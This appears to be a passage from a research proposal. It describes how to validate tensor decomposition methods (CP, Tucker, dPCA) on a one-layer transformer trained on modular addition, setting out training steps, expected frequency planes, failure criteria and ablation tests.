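It would be sensible to try these methods on a network whose circuit researchers already understand before trusting them on a language model. The following protocol is a proposal that no published study seems to have carried out. It uses the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which has 512 ReLU units and learns to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 113. Addition is a cleaner choice than subtraction because, according to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), frequencies outside the main ones hardly matter for addition, but some of them do for subtraction.

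The network represents $a$ and $b$ as sines and cosines of five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in the main run). Its attention and hidden layers combine these into $\cos(\omega_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(\omega_k(a+b))$, where $\omega_k=2\pi k/113$. The score of each candidate answer $y$ is a sum of terms $\cos(\omega_k(a+b-y))$, all of which peak at the correct answer. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a single frequency accounts for over 85% of the variance.

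The steps would be:

1. Train the network from five seeds and save it every 200 epochs for the first 14,000. Train one more copy without weight decay as a negative control, because Nanda and colleagues found that networks without any regularisation never learned to generalise.
2. Record the hidden units for all 12,769 pairs and average the pairs that have the same sum $c$. This gives a 512 × 70 × 113 tensor with about 4 million numbers.
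3. Subtract each neuron's mean over conditions at each checkpoint, then fit CP and Tucker. Fit dPCA separately to the unaveraged pairs.
4. Compare the results with the known frequencies and the weights.
5. Remove and restore the components at every checkpoint.

Averaging over pairs with the same sum cancels the waves that depend on $a$ alone, on $b$ alone or on $a-b$. If the neurons for each frequency grow in proportion, what remains is approximately

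$$x_{ntc}\approx\sum_{k}g_k(t)\,\big[p_{nk}\cos(\omega_kc)+q_{nk}\sin(\omega_kc)\big],$$

where $g_k(t)$ is the learning curve for frequency $k$. The formula has ten components, two for each frequency. Both members of a pair have the same learning curve, so CP cannot separate the sine from the cosine. The correct result is five planes, one per frequency, and different random starts should agree on the planes but not on the vectors within them. If two frequencies also grow in proportion, CP can only return their joint four-dimensional space, and this should not count against it.

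In dPCA, the term that contains the circuit's signal depends on the choice of labels. If the labels are $a$ and $b$, $\cos(\omega_k(a+b))$ averages to zero over either number, so it falls entirely in the interaction term, whereas if the labels are $a+b$ and $a-b$, it falls in the sum term. The second design is still balanced because 113 is odd, which means every combination of sum and difference occurs exactly once.

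| Method | What it should recover | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| CP | Five planes, each with condition factors that are waves of one key frequency | Less than 90% of a condition factor's variance at one frequency, although the learning curves clearly differ |
| Tucker | About ten neuron vectors, ten condition vectors and at most five checkpoint vectors | A condition subspace that misses any of the ten known waves |
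| dPCA | A ten-dimensional sum term, possibly with mixed frequencies | Components that cannot predict the sum for pairs left out of the fit |

The 90% threshold is a judgement, but results from Nanda and colleagues give it some support. When they read the relevant directions from the hidden units, a single wave explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. Some small extra components at multiples of the key frequencies would be acceptable, since ReLU units only approximate these waves. If the neurons' phases drift during training, CP will need more than two components per frequency, while Tucker will need no extra neuron or condition vectors.

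Models trained from other seeds should give planes of the same kind at different frequencies, and the copy trained without weight decay should give none. Multiplying a CP neuron factor by the weights from hidden units to outputs should also give scores that vary across the candidate answers as a wave of the same frequency. The factor should be concentrated on the neurons associated with that frequency, such as the 44 units that Nanda and colleagues assigned to frequency 14.

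Nanda and colleagues found ten directions in the output weights that extract the waves. Removing these directions from the hidden activations raised the loss from about $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing. Keeping only these directions halved the original loss. By the same standard, removing all five CP planes should bring the final network to about chance, and keeping only those planes should do little harm.

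When the two interventions are applied at earlier checkpoints, removing the planes should start to hurt performance on the training examples after about epoch 1,400 in the main run, as the network relies less on memorisation. Keeping only the planes should lower the loss on unseen pairs well before the intact network's loss on those pairs falls. If the CP learning curves rose only when the intact network began to generalise, the method would have missed most of the circuit's formation.

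This would still be an easy test for CP. The frequencies mostly use separate neurons, and their waves are uncorrelated over the 113 sums, so PCA on the final checkpoint may also recover the planes if the frequencies differ in strength. A harder version would replace the 512 neurons with 15 random weighted sums of them. The neuron directions for different frequencies would then overlap, so PCA should mix the frequencies, while CP should still separate them by their learning curves. Another version would use individual input pairs as conditions, because averaging by the correct answer uses information that nobody would have for an unknown circuit. If CP did no better than PCA on either version, we would have little reason to prefer it for a language model.
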